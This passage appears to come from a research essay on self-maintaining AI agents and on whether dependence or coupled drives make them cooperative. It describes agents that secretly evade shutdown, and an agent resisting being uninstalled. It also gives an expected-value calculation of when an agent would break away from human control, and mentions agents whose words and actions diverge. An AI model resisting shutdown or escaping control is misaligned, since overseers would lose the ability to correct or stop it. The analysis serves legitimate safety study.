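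Which side of the dispute is right depends partly on what the operators can see. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, ten secretly evade shutdown. Each round, the operators try to switch off 20% of the agents, chosen at random, and replace those they shut down with copies of agents still running. The evaders become the majority after 21 rounds if nobody catches them, but the trait dies out if the operators find and remove more than 20% of them each round. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that finding evaders takes some care, since an agent's words and actions matched in only 43% of self-preservation cases.

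Domestication is also a weaker reply for agents that have survival in place of an assigned goal. In the Kempner Institute's simulated worlds, nobody selects gentle agents for breeding, and attacking others is one way to get food. In defending the domestication view, Human Progress accepts that people should avoid letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Researchers who want agents to find their own way of living therefore have to either give up some control over which agents reproduce or keep selecting for docility, which means survival is no longer the only test.

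### Alignment as compatible survival

Some researchers who build self-maintaining agents think that a need to survive could make the agents safer. People depend on one another for food, work and protection, which gives even selfish people reasons to cooperate. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that AI agents could have similar reasons if those that respected society's values got more resources and support. They say that rules imposed from above need revision as society changes, whereas agents under this pressure would adapt by themselves.

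The report on OpenLife, in which language-model agents had to pay their own running costs, applies this idea to alignment. Masumori and colleagues propose understanding alignment as compatibility between the conditions different parties need to persist, rather than as obedience. Their agents relied on budgets, online platforms, human oversight and recognition from other agents, so harming those relations would have threatened the agents' own existence. The researchers saw no agent pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to bypass its containment, even without the instruction against self-preservation.

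Masumori and colleagues say that the agents' good behavior does not guarantee safety, because people metered their resources, watched what they did and could halt any of them. The agents may have behaved well because they valued their relations with people, or because they had no promising alternative. Because the agents had an allowance, the test also did not show what they would do if cooperation stopped keeping them alive.

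### When one agent's need becomes another's

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, used simulations to test what it takes for an agent with its own needs to help another. In the simplest experiment, only one agent, the Possessor, could reach food. At each step it could eat or pass food to its Partner. A fed agent had a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step without food. The episode ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row.

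A Possessor that had to satisfy only its own need almost never passed food. Letting it observe the Partner's hunger made no difference. It began to share only when the Partner's drive became part of its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

With this coupling alone, the Possessor couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food often and indiscriminately. With observation added, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it. Looking one step ahead, a fed Possessor that passes food to a hungry Partner is certain to relieve one unit of hunger and takes a 10% risk of the same hunger itself, so sharing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. The weight of 0.5 was well above this threshold. With a weight below it, the same agent would keep the food even if its Partner starved.

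The result counts against the idea that dependence alone makes agents cooperate. The Possessor's episode ended if the Partner starved, so the Possessor could continue only while the Partner survived. But its reward came only from changes in its drive, with no penalty for the episode ending, so this dependence had little effect on what it learned.

In a later experiment, both agents could move and gather food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Although each might one day need the other's help, uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, while coupled agents did. In one recorded case, a coupled agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again. Agents that could repay favours or punish neglect might learn to cooperate for selfish reasons, but these experiments don't show this.

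The coupled agents could also learn to infer each other's needs from outward expressions. Each learned how its own energy level showed in its expression, then applied the same rule to its partner. This worked because both expressed their needs in exactly the same way. A machine that assumed people express their needs as it does could easily misread them. If it learned only from expressions, it might also find that making someone look content was easier than helping them.

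Even an agent with accurate concern for people may not accept their control. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Someone might well be glad that it did, but an agent that resists for other people's sake is still resisting human control, and it may be mistaken about what those people need.

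### Can an agent outgrow its dependence?

An agent that cooperates because it needs people has a reason to stop once it can manage without them. Suppose cooperating is worth 1 per step to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, or 100 in total. Breaking away would be worth 150 if it worked and nothing if people caught the agent and deleted it. The agent should cooperate whether its chance of success is 10% or 60%, but break away once the chance exceeds two-thirds. Its values are the same throughout, so years of good behaviour below the threshold reveal little about what it will do above it.

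Dogs have never faced this choice on a large scale, because they haven't come close to matching their breeders' power. An artificial agent might gain comparable power over its designers by earning money, copying itself or finding other agents to rely on. The OpenLife agents' protocol for rescuing an agent from a failed machine was a small step in this direction. Its purpose was harmless, and the group had to agree that the machine was dead before using it. But a similar system could keep an agent running after people had decided to stop it.

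People could keep an agent partly dependent on them, for example by controlling the computers it runs on. But the agent would have a reason to get around that control, and people would have to maintain it for as long as the agent's abilities kept growing.

Coupling is more robust in this respect, because it changes what the agent values and not just what it can get away with. If breaking away would leave people worse off by 120, and the agent counted their loss at half weight, even a certain escape would be worth only 90 to it, less than the 100 it gets from cooperating. Growing stronger wouldn't change that. Omohundro argues that capable systems will generally try to preserve their own goals. If so, such an agent would also try to keep its concern for people. But it would defend a badly chosen weight just as firmly, so the designer would need to get the weight right before the agent became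 strong enough to resist correction.
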